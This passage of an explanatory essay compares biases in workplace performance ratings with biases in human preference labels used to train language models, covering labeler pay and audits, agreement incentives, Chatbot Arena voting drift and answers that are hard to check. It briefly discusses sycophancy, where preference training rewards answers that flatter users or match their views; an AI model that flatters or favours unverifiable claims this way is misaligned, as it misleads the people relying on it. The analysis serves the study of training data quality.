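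That would make leniency harmless rather than helpful. Bol attributes the benefit to employees working harder when they feel fairly treated. The lenient managers may also have been better managers, as many high raters at the Scandinavian firm seemed to be.

### Undeserved low ratings discourage people more

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of wrong ratings from the effect of good management. In *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal*, Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016) let 84 people in Rome, mostly students, choose whether to skip a dull task or spend 40 minutes on it, counting the ones in tables of digits. Anyone who reached a target, set at 90% of their own earlier pace, was supposed to earn €6.60.

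A computer acted as supervisor and made mistakes at a rate participants knew in advance. Under the severe contract, it denied the reward to 80% of those who earned it. Under the lenient contract, it gave the reward to 80% of those who hadn't. Participants decided whether they would work under each contract before the computer picked one at random. Some could earn only the reward, and others also received €5.28 whatever they did.

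| Contract | Chance of reward if you work | Chance of reward if you don't | Average gain from working | Chose to work, no base pay | Chose to work, €5.28 base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 100% | 0% | €6.60 | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Severe | 20% | 0% | €1.32 | 32.5% | 54.5% |
| Lenient | 100% | 80% | €1.32 | 62.5% | 70.5% |

Working raises the chance of the reward by 20 percentage points under both biased contracts. Even people who dislike risk should therefore find them equally attractive, according to the standard model. Marchegiani and colleagues explain the difference by loss aversion, which means that a disappointment weighs more than an equally large pleasant surprise. In their model,

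value of working = reward × (1 − α − β) × [1 + (L − 1) × (β − α)]

Here α is the chance that someone who works goes unrewarded, β is the chance that someone who doesn't work gets the reward, and L is how many times more a disappointment weighs than an equally large pleasant surprise. If L is 1, the last bracket disappears and the two biases do equal harm. If L is 2, a typical estimate, working is worth only €0.26 under the severe contract but €2.38 under the lenient one. The difference arises because working under the severe contract replaces a certain zero with a gamble that usually ends in disappointment, while working under the lenient contract replaces a gamble with certain pay.

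Marchegiani and colleagues acknowledge that fear of regret predicts the same pattern, since someone who works for nothing wishes they had left. Leniency did better than severity, but about 20 percentage points fewer people worked under the lenient contract than under the fair one, so the experiment doesn't explain why Bol's lenient managers got better results. The reason may be partly how employees feel about a person who treats them generously, which an experiment that uses a computer in place of a manager can't test.

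### Praise works only on people who believe it

A high rating can also make employees more confident and so more willing to try. Kamphorst and Swank show that this depends on how much employees trust the manager's judgment. If employees are unsure of their own ability but certain that the manager can judge it, undeserved praise can't damage the manager's reputation, so the manager praises everyone. Employees know this, so they learn nothing from the praise. If they are certain that the manager can't judge their ability, they also ignore the praise.

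In Kamphorst and Swank's model, praise is informative only while employees are unsure how well their manager judges performance. During that time, a manager who praises an employee with good reason to think their own work is poor risks looking incompetent, and so has a reason to hold back. Kamphorst and Swank expect praise to lose its effect as employees get to know their manager, which would limit what a firm can gain from leniency in the long run.

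Employees lose trust in a manager whose rating seems wrong to them. Kamphorst and Swank suggest that a manager who can't judge performance may therefore prefer a middle grade, which never differs much from what an employee believes. This would be another cause of centrality.

### The case for some compression

Compression weakens incentives, but a firm may still want some of it. The economist Bentley MacLeod showed in 2003 that when nobody can verify a rating, the best contract compresses ratings more than it would if performance were verifiable. Employees who think a low rating is unjust may retaliate in ways that hurt the firm without helping anyone. Because each low rating carries this risk, the firm may do best to reserve low ratings for the very worst results, which are the clearest sign of shirking, and to treat everyone else alike.

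Prendergast and Topel raise the possibility that there are also reasons to withhold employees' relative standing. Telling Emil he is the best on the team means telling the others they aren't. Kamphorst and Swank cite a model by Crutzen, Swank and Visser in which supervisors tend to avoid such comparisons, even though the comparisons could give employees useful information.

### Forced distributions

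A forced distribution makes supervisors put a fixed share of employees in each grade. General Electric made the practice famous in the 1980s by ranking 20% of its employees as top performers, 70% as average and 10% as poor, and firing the last group.

In an experiment reported in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013), supervisors rated workers, whose bonuses depended on the ratings. Productivity was 6 to 12% higher under a forced distribution, which required supervisors to give differentiated grades, than when they could rate freely. The gain was less clear among participants who had already worked under free ratings. When workers could easily sabotage each other, the forced distribution lowered productivity.

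Sabotage also occurs outside the laboratory when pay depends on beating colleagues. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List studied more than 80 workers who phoned donors. Relative pay made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage. An unexpected bonus reduced the misbehavior substantially.

Even without sabotage, employees who compete for grades have less reason to help each other. *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration* (Loberg, Nüesch and Foege, 2021) reports three experiments in which a supervisor divided a bonus among three employees after every round. Some supervisors could divide it as they liked, while others had to give two-thirds to one employee, one-third to another and nothing to the last.

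| Task | Measure | Free division | Forced division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards alone | Seconds needed | 314 | 274 |
| Sorting cards as a team | Seconds needed | 395 | 472 |
| Estimating a number from shared clues | Average error | 8.1% | 20.6% |

In the last task, each employee held a clue that the others needed. For example, when the group had to work out Brazil's population, one employee knew how it compared with Egypt's, another how Egypt's compared with Spain's, and another how Spain's compared with Germany's. Employees under the forced division made 5.2 useful remarks per round in the group's chat instead of 8.2. Their amount of small talk did not clearly change, which suggests that they were withholding information rather than talking less.

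Supervisors who were free to choose divided the money almost equally, especially in the two group tasks, and their teams did better than those under a forced distribution. Loberg and colleagues call this near-equal division centrality bias, but it worked well in these tasks. Each experiment had only 20 teams, however, and the forced distribution required large gaps in pay as well as in ratings, so a milder one might do less damage.

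Fixed shares also fit small teams badly. Suppose 20% of a firm's employees are excellent and the firm assigns them to teams of five at random. A rule of one top grade per team is right for only 41% of teams. Another 33% have no excellent member, and 26% have at least two. According to the NZ Herald, managers have met quotas for the bottom grade by giving it to newcomers or by keeping poor performers on the team to fill it.

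A company-wide limit avoids the small-team problem, but some employees still fall just below the cutoff. Bond (2025), in *Cut to the Curve*, studied a pharmaceutical company with 6,740 employees that aimed to give its top two grades to at most 20% of them. In 2016, managers nominated about 26% of employees for those grades, and executives lowered 14% of the nominees (about 250 people) to "solid", the grade most employees received.

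The downgraded employees were at least 34% more likely to quit than nominees who kept their top grade. The company had tried to prevent this by training managers to apply consistent standards, keeping grades separate from promotion decisions, and letting managers give the downgraded employees larger bonuses than their top-ranked colleagues. Both groups had received similar grades the year before, so differences in quality probably didn't cause the departures. Executives downgraded more people on teams with several nominees, so having strong colleagues put an employee's grade at greater risk.

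Forced distributions may also affect men and women differently. In *Contemporary Performance Management Practices and the Gender Pay Gap*, Grabner, Klein and Sedatole (2026) compared more than 23,000 employees in 150 organizations. Within the same rank, the pay gap was wider where organizations used forced distributions and narrower where they used calibration committees. *Forced Ranking Systems and Gender Gaps in Job Tenure* reports that women leave their jobs sooner than men, and that the difference shrinks when firms abandon forced ranking.

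### Calibration committees

More than half of firms in a 2012 survey cited by Grabner and colleagues used calibration committees. The direct supervisor proposes a rating, then a committee of more senior managers compares it with ratings from other teams and can change it. Unlike a supervisor who sees only one team, the committee can notice when someone gives a 5 for work that earns a 3 elsewhere.

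Demeré, Sedatole and Woods (2019), in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, studied committees at a multinational. The committees lowered about 20% of all ratings and raised about 5%. They mostly lowered ratings from generous supervisors and raised ratings from strict ones, and ratings became more consistent between supervisors.

In an article for SF Magazine, the researchers add that supervisors generally followed the correction the next year, giving a lower rating to someone whose rating the committee had cut. But the committees also made ratings more compressed, because most changes brought high ratings closer to the average. They therefore reduced leniency partly by increasing centrality, which was the more harmful bias for later performance in Bol's study.

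More consistent ratings also aren't necessarily more accurate. A committee that sees unusually high ratings has to decide whether the supervisor is lenient or the team is good, and it usually knows less about the work than the supervisor does. Committees can get some practice at this in training. The *Performance Management Officer Manual* from the US Office of Personnel Management provides exercises with invented employees, evidence about their work, and a scoring key. An agency can use the key to check its committees' ratings against an agreed answer, which it doesn't have for real employees.

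Supervisors can also influence a committee through what they tell it. Bol, Braga De Aguiar and Lill studied 737 employees and 114 supervisors at one company and found evidence that supervisors shared information strategically. A supervisor who wants a high rating for Ben can describe his successes and leave out his missed deadlines.

A firm can discourage deliberate inflation by judging supervisors on how they rate. At the professional services firm that Grabner and colleagues studied, supervisors presented their subordinates to a committee, then left the room while the committee evaluated the supervisors themselves. The researchers looked for signs of deliberate inflation among 952 supervisors, such as whether the committee had cut a supervisor's ratings by more than the average, or whether the supervisor had submitted ratings in advance for strong employees but not for weak ones.

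Grabner and colleagues argue that the firm had good reason to give lower ratings to supervisors who inflated their subordinates' ratings, and to promote those whose ratings were well spread. A lower rating reduces a supervisor's pay within the year, so it discourages inflation quickly. The ability to distinguish levels of performance takes longer to develop and matters more in higher jobs, which involve supervising more people. But spread is an imperfect sign of that ability, as it was at the Japanese manufacturer. An ambitious supervisor could exaggerate small differences to look discerning.

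### More raters, and comparisons instead of grades

Averaging several ratings reduces the effect of any one evaluator's favoritism and of luck in the work that evaluator saw. In the earlier example, where supervisors' markups had a standard deviation of 5 points, one supervisor's ratings predicted 40% of the variation in competence. The average of three such ratings predicts 66% if the supervisors see different samples of the work and differ independently in generosity. The figure falls to 53% if all three watch the same presentation, because their ratings then reflect the same luck, and to 47% if they see different samples but have the same favorites. A firm therefore gains most from raters who know the employee from different settings. Averaging does not reduce leniency that all the raters share.

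Colleagues often know the work best, but they may have a stake in the result. If Dev and Emil share a bonus pool, each gains from rating the other low, though they may rate each other high if they depend on each other's help. *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* (Grieder and Schuhmacher, 2025) notes that it is still unclear how firms should use such ratings for pay without distorting them. In the comparison of 150 organizations, most systems with several raters had no effect on the gender pay gap, but "360 evaluations", which collect opinions from people all around an employee, were associated with a wider gap.

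An evaluator can also compare employees instead of grading each one. A supervisor who adds 15 points to everyone still ranks Emil above Dev, so leniency doesn't affect the ranking. Compression matters less, because shrinking everyone's distance from the average leaves the order unchanged. If Alice sees one performance from each of two employees whose competence differs by 10 points, she picks the better one 88% of the time whether her slope is 1 or 0.64. When they differ by only 2 points, she picks the better one 59% of the time, because luck more often determines who performs better.

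Comparison doesn't remove favoritism. If Alice adds 5 points to a friend's rating and has a slope of 0.64, the friend can outrank someone who performed up to 7.8 points better. With a slope of 1, the same favor would overcome a lead of only 5 points. Compression therefore still distorts a ranking when the evaluator has favorites.

A ranking also doesn't show how good anyone is. Emil comes first on his team with a true score of 70, while Farah, with 75, might come third on hers. To choose between them, the firm needs an evaluator who knows both, but it will often have to ask someone who knows neither well. The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly, from 10 pairs in a team of five to 1,225 in a department of 50.

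### Rotating supervisors

If long relationships produce favoritism, a firm can rotate supervisors regularly. Rotation also gives the firm a second opinion on every employee. Supervisors may hesitate to exaggerate if they know a successor will soon rate the same people.

The drawback of rotation is that new supervisors know less about their employees. With Alice's numbers, a supervisor who has observed employees for one year and has no favorites gives ratings that predict 64% of the variation in competence. After three years, still without favorites, the ratings would predict 84%. But if the supervisor develops favors and grudges with a standard deviation of 5 points over those three years, the ratings predict only 58%, and the firm would have done better to rotate. The two policies do equally well at a standard deviation of about 4 points. Rotation therefore suits jobs in which a supervisor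 can judge the work quickly, but works badly for jobs whose results take years to appear.

Seniority rules go further and leave the supervisor no room for favors, as Prendergast and Topel pointed out, but they also don't reward good work. If half of a raise depends on years of service and half on the rating, each rating point earns Dev $5 instead of $10, which weakens his incentive as much as a slope of 0.5 would.

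### Algorithms that managers can ignore

Some firms use software to rate employees from data such as sales or customer feedback. The managers who decide whether to use these ratings still have relationships with their employees to protect. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes a study in which Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys presented 242 experienced managers with a hypothetical employee and an algorithm that scored the employee's customer relationships. About 60% of the managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, compared with about 42% when it recommended a low one. Managers who worried more about their relationship with the employee tended to be more reluctant to use the low rating.

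Leniency and centrality both return when managers follow an algorithm selectively. Suppose an accurate algorithm gives Ben a 40 and Dev a 60, and managers who ignore it add 15 points. At the experiment's rates, Ben would get 48.7 on average and Dev 66. Both ratings are too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 17.3. People may also scrutinize a rating less if it seems to come from a neutral algorithm rather than a manager.

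Use of the low rating rose to 63% when managers could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, but letting them adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use it. The researchers attribute the increase to managers feeling that they understood the algorithm. But a manager who can change the weights can also search for ones that favor a friend, so a firm that allows this should check the final ratings as well as how often managers use the algorithm. Making the algorithm compulsory would prevent selective use, but would also discard what the manager knows that isn't in the data.

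### Ratings for rewards and ratings for information

Many of these remedies face the same conflict. A firm wants to use ratings both to set rewards, so that people work harder, and to learn who is good at what, but tying rewards to ratings gives evaluators a reason to distort them. Paying evaluators for accuracy worked on MTurk, but it requires a true score to compare each rating with, and a firm that had one would have little need for the rating.

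A firm could collect two ratings, one for pay and a confidential one for training and job assignments. The pay rating could then be somewhat lenient, as Bol's results suggest it should be, without misleading the people who decide on promotions. But supervisors would have to believe that the firm will never use the confidential rating for rewards.

Grabner and colleagues explain why such a promise is hard to keep, using the example of a firm whose supervisors inflate ratings to make themselves look good. The firm could promise to ignore subordinates' ratings when it evaluates the supervisor. If supervisors believed this, they would have no reason to inflate, and the ratings would become an excellent measure of how well they manage, so the firm would want to use them after all. Supervisors can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise and keep inflating.

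## What pressures does a preference-data labeler work under?

Many preference-data labelers work for contractors, and some never learn whose model they are judging. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes about 1,400 raters in the United States who work on Google's AI products but are employed by GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. Generalist raters start at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, earn $20 or more for the same kind of work. One super rater, the former schoolteacher Ricardo Levario, often graded and rewrote AI answers.

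Developers also pay for specialist knowledge. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for people such as programmers, lawyers and investment bankers, who find the work through brokers like Mercor and Surge. Rates vary widely within a field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $24 an hour at one platform and $300 at another for work in law, medicine and finance that was open to US residents on December 4, 2026. These are advertised rates, and workers can't count on steady hours.

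科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined Mercor after losing her work to AI. On her first project she wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and checklists of what made an answer ideal. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. The offer for her next project came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting, and she worked until she had to sleep. She rated real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English.

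Users become labelers too when a developer trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They are unpaid, get no guidelines, and rate answers to their own questions.

### What a careful label costs the labeler

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% earned anything for time without tasks. More than half of those with a set time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey and recruited partly through worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented.

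Wages are much lower in the Philippines, where workers at a site of the data company Appen earn about $278 a month. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores working conditions, gave the site 4 points out of 10. On some projects, workers must log eight hours of active time a day, and they are counted as idle after two minutes without activity. One worker said she asks colleagues to click her mouse while she goes to the toilet. She tags items in thousands of images a day. At 2,000 images in eight hours, she would have about 14 seconds for each. Most of the work at this site is image tagging and content moderation, so preference labelers may have more time per item.

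Online platforms usually pay by the task. Fairwork (2025) rated such platforms against its standards and gave Prolific 5 points out of 10, Appen 3, Remotasks 2 and Amazon Mechanical Turk 0. A missing point means only that the researchers lacked evidence that the platform met a standard.

Suppose a platform pays 50 cents per comparison. A labeler who reads both answers and checks the facts takes four minutes and earns $7.50 an hour, while one who skims takes one minute and earns $30. The platform audits one label in 20, and careful labels pass 90% of the time, compared with 70% for skimmed ones. Skimming therefore raises the chance of failing an audit by only one percentage point per comparison. It saves three minutes, which are worth 75 cents if the labeler's time is worth $15 an hour, so being careful makes financial sense only if a failed audit costs the labeler at least $75. A fine that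 large would be unreasonable for a 50-cent task, but losing the job may cost the labeler that much.

Some companies base piece rates on how long a task takes. According to *Who Powers AI?* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025), Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that mainly labels images, times tasks in trials and then sets a rate that should come to at least €5 an hour. Anyone who works faster than average still earns more. Hourly pay removes that incentive to rush, but workers under a tight time limit still have to hurry.

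### Working for the auditor

A labeler's supervisors mostly see performance metrics. One in five Appen workers surveyed by Fairwork struggled to meet their targets and were reprimanded for it, and repeated failure can lead to dismissal. Appen workers can appeal against a quality audit. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expects its content moderators to be 97% accurate but forbids them to ask each other too many questions.

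An accuracy target can be too high for a rater to reach by honest judgment alone. Suppose the guidelines settle 90% of cases, and the rater and an auditor agree on half of the rest. A conscientious rater then scores 95%. To reach 97%, the rater has to learn how the auditors tend to decide the unclear cases.

GlobalLogic also restricted employees' use of its online social channels. Levario told Fortune (2025) that the policy came after he circulated a union survey on pay. Raters who can't talk to each other will interpret unclear guidelines differently. But their mistakes will be more independent, so averaging their labels removes more of the error.

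### Which of a manager's motives remain

Most of the reasons that managers have for inflating a rating depend on the rated party being a person.

| Manager's motive | Contractor rating a stranger's conversation | User rating their own conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the rated party's pay | None | None |
| Fear of an awkward conversation | None | None, but the answer itself may be bad news |
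| Fear of retaliation | None | None |
| Lasting relationship | Little | Possible with a familiar assistant |
| Effort of looking closely | Strong, because of time limits | Strong, because nobody pays for it |
| Wish for a good rating from one's own boss | Strong, because the job depends on it | None |

On MTurk, the worker's bonus made raters lenient toward strangers, but a language model earns no bonus. A labeler also doesn't have to explain a low rating to the model or rely on its help the next day.

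The last two motives may well be stronger for a contractor than for a manager. A manager with a team of five writes five appraisals a year, while a labeler who spends four minutes on each comparison makes 120 in an eight-hour day, so any time saved per rating adds up quickly. A contractor's boss may also see little except the labels, whereas a manager's boss also cares about sales, costs and much else.

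In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, a concern few managers have when they rate employees. That belief could make labelers resentful or careless, but the survey doesn't show that it affects their ratings.

The missing motives can reappear when other people review a labeler's work. Katya's first project sent her work to reviewers, and a reviewer who fails a colleague's work may cost that colleague their income. Reviewers therefore have the same reason to be lenient as any manager. If they are lenient, the developer will think the labels are better than they are.

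### When the evaluator receives the bad news

A manager who has to give Ana a low rating dreads telling her. When Ana rates a chatbot's answers about her own work, she is both the rater and the person who hears the bad news. Suppose she asks for comments on her business plan and gets two answers. The first includes a warning that the plan loses money on every order, and the second contains praise and a suggestion for a better title. Ana can mark the first answer down with a click, and nobody will ask her to justify it.

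A manager who is reluctant to deliver bad news overrates weak work, whereas a user who dislikes hearing it may underrate an honest answer. The MTurk workers reacted similarly when they left less money to raters who had underrated them.

There is little direct evidence that users do this to chatbots. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing preference data, which found that labelers were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common name for preference training.) Agreeing with people's opinions isn't the same as sparing them criticism, although people tend to like both.

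Katya had no stake in the conversations she rated. If a chatbot bluntly corrected a learner's English, the learner might feel hurt, but Katya wouldn't. She might still mark the answer down because her instructions asked about tone, or because she imagined how the learner felt. A contractor who invents a business plan to test a chatbot also has no stake in the conversation, since nobody loses anything if the plan is bad.

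Users know more about their own situation than contractors do. A user can see at once whether a suggested formula works in her spreadsheet, while a contractor may have to guess. Users' ratings are most useful when they can check the answer immediately, and least reliable when the answer is an unwelcome judgment that they can't confirm until later.

### Paying for labels that have no right answer

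An employer who wants careful labels has to recognize them. That is hard when two careful people can prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a labeler who reads some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest:

chance of choosing A = care × p + (1 − care) × ½

If a labeler reads half the pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest, and a careful labeler has a 90% chance of preferring A, then A wins 70% of the time. A developer who sees 70% can't tell whether the labelers were careless or divided. The developer can't tell from the quality of the finished model either, because developers mix labels from many people.

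Many companies, including Labelbox and Scale AI, instead measure how consistent labelers are with each other. For its most difficult expert data, Scale AI has experts discuss their answers until they reach a consensus, and then a person does a final check. Seeking agreement makes sense for problems with a correct solution, but less so for matters of taste. commandAGI's *Quality Control*, the documentation of a small vendor, sets a target of more than 70% agreement with other labelers and says the company flags people who often disagree with the majority. If honest labelers split 60–40 on a pair, two of them agree only 52% of the time. They reach 70% only when the split is about 82–18.

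Paying labelers for agreement rewards them for guessing what others will choose. Suppose Gita earns 10 cents whenever her label matches another labeler's. Answer A reads better than B, but Gita notices a legal error in A that she expects 70% of labelers to miss. Choosing B, the answer she thinks is better, earns her 3 cents on average, while choosing A earns her 7. If everyone reasons this way, labels that should split 70–30 will be nearly unanimous for A, and the developer won't see the objections of the labelers who noticed the error.

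Liu, Wang and colleagues propose having labelers judge some of their pairs a second time. In the next table, a hypothetical careful labeler always makes the same choice both times but agrees with an expert on only 75% of pairs because their tastes differ.

| Share of pairs read carefully | Agreement with expert | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 75% | 69% | 78% |
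| 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 25% | 56% | 53% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

Asking labelers to label the same pairs twice separates a fully careful labeler from a mostly careful one much better than comparing their labels with an expert's. The expert comparison is slightly better at distinguishing the most careless labelers. Self-consistency checks detect random labeling but miss bias, since a labeler who always picks the longer answer will agree with themselves every time without reading either answer.

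The company must also decide how pay should depend on the check. It could pay a bonus to everyone who passes, or let pay rise steadily with measured quality. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful each labeler is. With n checked items, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay, and to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Going from 100 checked items to 400 therefore cuts the loss to about 25% of its earlier size under steadily rising pay and 44% under a bonus. They prove that no other contract shrinks the loss faster than 1/n.

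Earlier work by Frick and colleagues found that bonuses are the better choice when workers can choose only among a few levels of effort. But a labeler can ease off a little at a time, which is harder to detect than not working at all. These results describe how quickly the loss shrinks but not its size, so a simple bonus may still do well enough in practice.

The other proposed check is to hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that such questions should have almost certain answers and look like the rest of the work. A careful labeler may fail a question whose answer is a matter of taste, and a careless one may notice a question that stands out and read only that one. They used a reward model to select questions from preference data and tested them on Prolific.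 The questions revealed labelers' behavior better than a standard survey check, which tells people to pick a particular option to prove they are reading.

Golden questions work best on easy pairs, so a labeler could pass them all and still favor flattery or length when two answers are close in quality. A reward model that has learned this preference might also select golden questions that reward the same preference.

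### Labelers under strain

Working conditions might affect which answers labelers like as well as how carefully they read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this rater state bias. They suggest that labelers under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and postpone practical advice.

If many labelers shift in the same direction, averaging their labels won't remove the shift. In one of the paper's examples, 20% of labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47, which raises the comforting answer's score by 0.12 points relative to the other answer's. Agreement checks may miss this because people who work under the same conditions can share the bias.

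Shared conditions also make a workforce less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1. Their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent labelers. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but doesn't make it larger.

All these figures are assumptions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but report no experiment. The evidence that data work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that the strain changes preference labels. Tired labelers might just as plausibly prefer short answers to comforting ones.

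The first of the paper's five predictions is that labelers prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing material. Only companies have the records needed to test this. The other four predictions are about the finished models. For example, models are predicted to offer more validation on prompts about grief or loneliness than on factual questions. The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, collect at least five answers to each, and measure how early validation appears and how much the models offer compared with practical advice.

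A planned pilot would try these measures on three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. Another language model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for that training, so the pilot can't show whether stressed labelers caused any difference between the versions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the pilot as a test of the measuring instrument only.

A company that already has people label some pairs twice could test the hypothesis more directly. It could have labelers judge the same pairs before and after a week of moderating violent content, and compare their changes with those of colleagues who spent the week on neutral material. Rater state bias would shift the first group's choices toward comforting responses, while carelessness would change choices in both directions.

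## Which of the three distortions survive in preference labels?

Leniency drops out when one labeler compares two answers, just as it does when a supervisor ranks a team. Suppose the rating equation also describes how the labeler judges each answer, with quality in place of performance, and the labeler picks the answer with the higher judgment. The constant is part of both judgments, so it can't affect which is higher. In the Bradley–Terry formula, where chance takes the place of the noise, this gives

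P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[slope × (q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub>) + liking<sub>A</sub> − liking<sub>B</sub>]))

where q<sub>A</sub> and q<sub>B</sub> are the true qualities of the two answers. The table applies the formula to a pair in which one answer is better by 1 point on the reward model's scale. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements.

| Labeler | Gap between judgments | Better answer chosen |
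|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 73% |
| Lenient, adds 15 to both answers | 1 | 73% |
| Compresses, with a slope of 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Likes a feature of the worse answer, worth 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Slope of 0.5 and the same liking | −0.5 | 38% |

It takes both the lower slope and the liked feature to make the worse answer win most of the time, just as it took both compression and favoritism to put Ben ahead of Emil.

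The cancellation also holds in a wider family of models for learning scores from comparisons, described in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), because in all of them the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores.

Compression matters only if it reduces the effect of quality on the labeler's choices relative to the effect of chance. A labeler who reads carefully but avoids the ends of the scale makes the same choices as one who uses the whole scale, just as Alice ranked employees equally well at either slope. But a labeler who skims, reading half the pairs carefully and flipping a coin on the rest, also picks the better answer only 62% of the time.

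Favoritism toward the author also cancels out if both answers come from the same model. Favoritism can then affect the label only through something that one answer has and the other lacks.

### A test on models that never changed

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website, offer a way to check whether an evaluator's constant cancels. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. Choosing a winner requires only a comparison, but voting "both are bad" depends on the voter's own standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models that standard as a threshold, and a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below it. Raising the threshold by 5 points has the same effect as lowering the voter's constant by 5.

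In 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters had become more severe. If severity cancels out in a comparison, the stronger model should still have won the same share of the votes that named a winner. It did in 2024, when 92% of these votes were cast. Its share stayed at about two-thirds, and the margin of error for the change over the period was about 2 points in either direction. Meanwhile, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

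The early data fit less well, because the stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months after May 2023, though few people voted then, and they compared only a small set of models. Cancellation also doesn't guarantee a stable share on a site with a "both are bad" button, because as voters reject more pairs, the pairs for which they still pick a winner may become easier or harder to judge.

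Chen and colleagues found that the rejection rate rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts without follow-up questions, so harder questions can't explain the whole increase. New, more critical voters can't explain all of it either, because among voters active for at least a month, the same voter's rejection rate rose by 1.90 points a month. However, Arena's log identifies voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people sharing a connection.

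### Where leniency remains

Leniency distorts preference labels again whenever a developer treats scores from different labelers as if they were on the same scale. A weak answer scored by a lenient labeler can then outscore a better answer scored by an accurate one, just as Emil's rating beat Farah's, even though either labeler would have picked the better answer in a direct comparison.

Differences of this kind are large among crowd workers. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, had workers on Lancers, an online marketplace for small jobs, rate restaurant reviews and personal profiles from 1 to 5. The workers' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Some of that spread is due to chance, because not everyone rated the same texts. To pool the ratings, they give each worker a separate constant, similar to each rater's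 severity number in the facets model.

Approval clicks also depend on a threshold. A lenient user clicks thumbs-up on an answer that a strict user rejects. This does little harm if lenient and strict users differ only in the topics they ask about, because the policy's training compares only answers to the same prompt. It does more harm if they see different kinds of answers. For example, a developer who pooled approvals from 2023 and 2024 would overrate the older models, because users judged their answers by a lower standard.

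In the Arena votes, approval did not rise even though the models improved, so approval alone would have been misleading. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet voters called both answers bad in 19.4% of votes at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift because voters became harsher toward nearly all models at once. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in severity from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could make the same correction by mixing some old, unchanged answers into each new batch to be labeled.

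Filtering reintroduces leniency, even in comparisons. If a developer keeps only answers that score 4 or more, a labeler who adds a point to each score lets through answers that deserve a 3. Some datasets also let labelers mark both answers as invalid. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset that drops a pair if even one labeler does this, so the severest labeler decides which pairs are used to train the reward model. If severe labelers mostly reject answers to difficult questions, the reward model will learn little about those questions.

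### Answers that are hard to check

The constant cancels only if it is the same for both answers. In Golman and Bhatia's model it can differ, because evaluators add more when they are less certain. Suppose Alice rates answers instead of employees, with the same average of 50, spread (θ = 8) and dislike of underrating (λ = 6) as before. One answer makes broad claims that she can hardly check, so her impression of it has a typical error (σ) of 6. The other gives figures that she can look up, so the typical error is 2. By the formula, she adds 5.1 points to the first answer and 2.1 to the second. If both are of average quality, she rates them 55.1 and 52.1 on average and tends to prefer the one she can hardly check.

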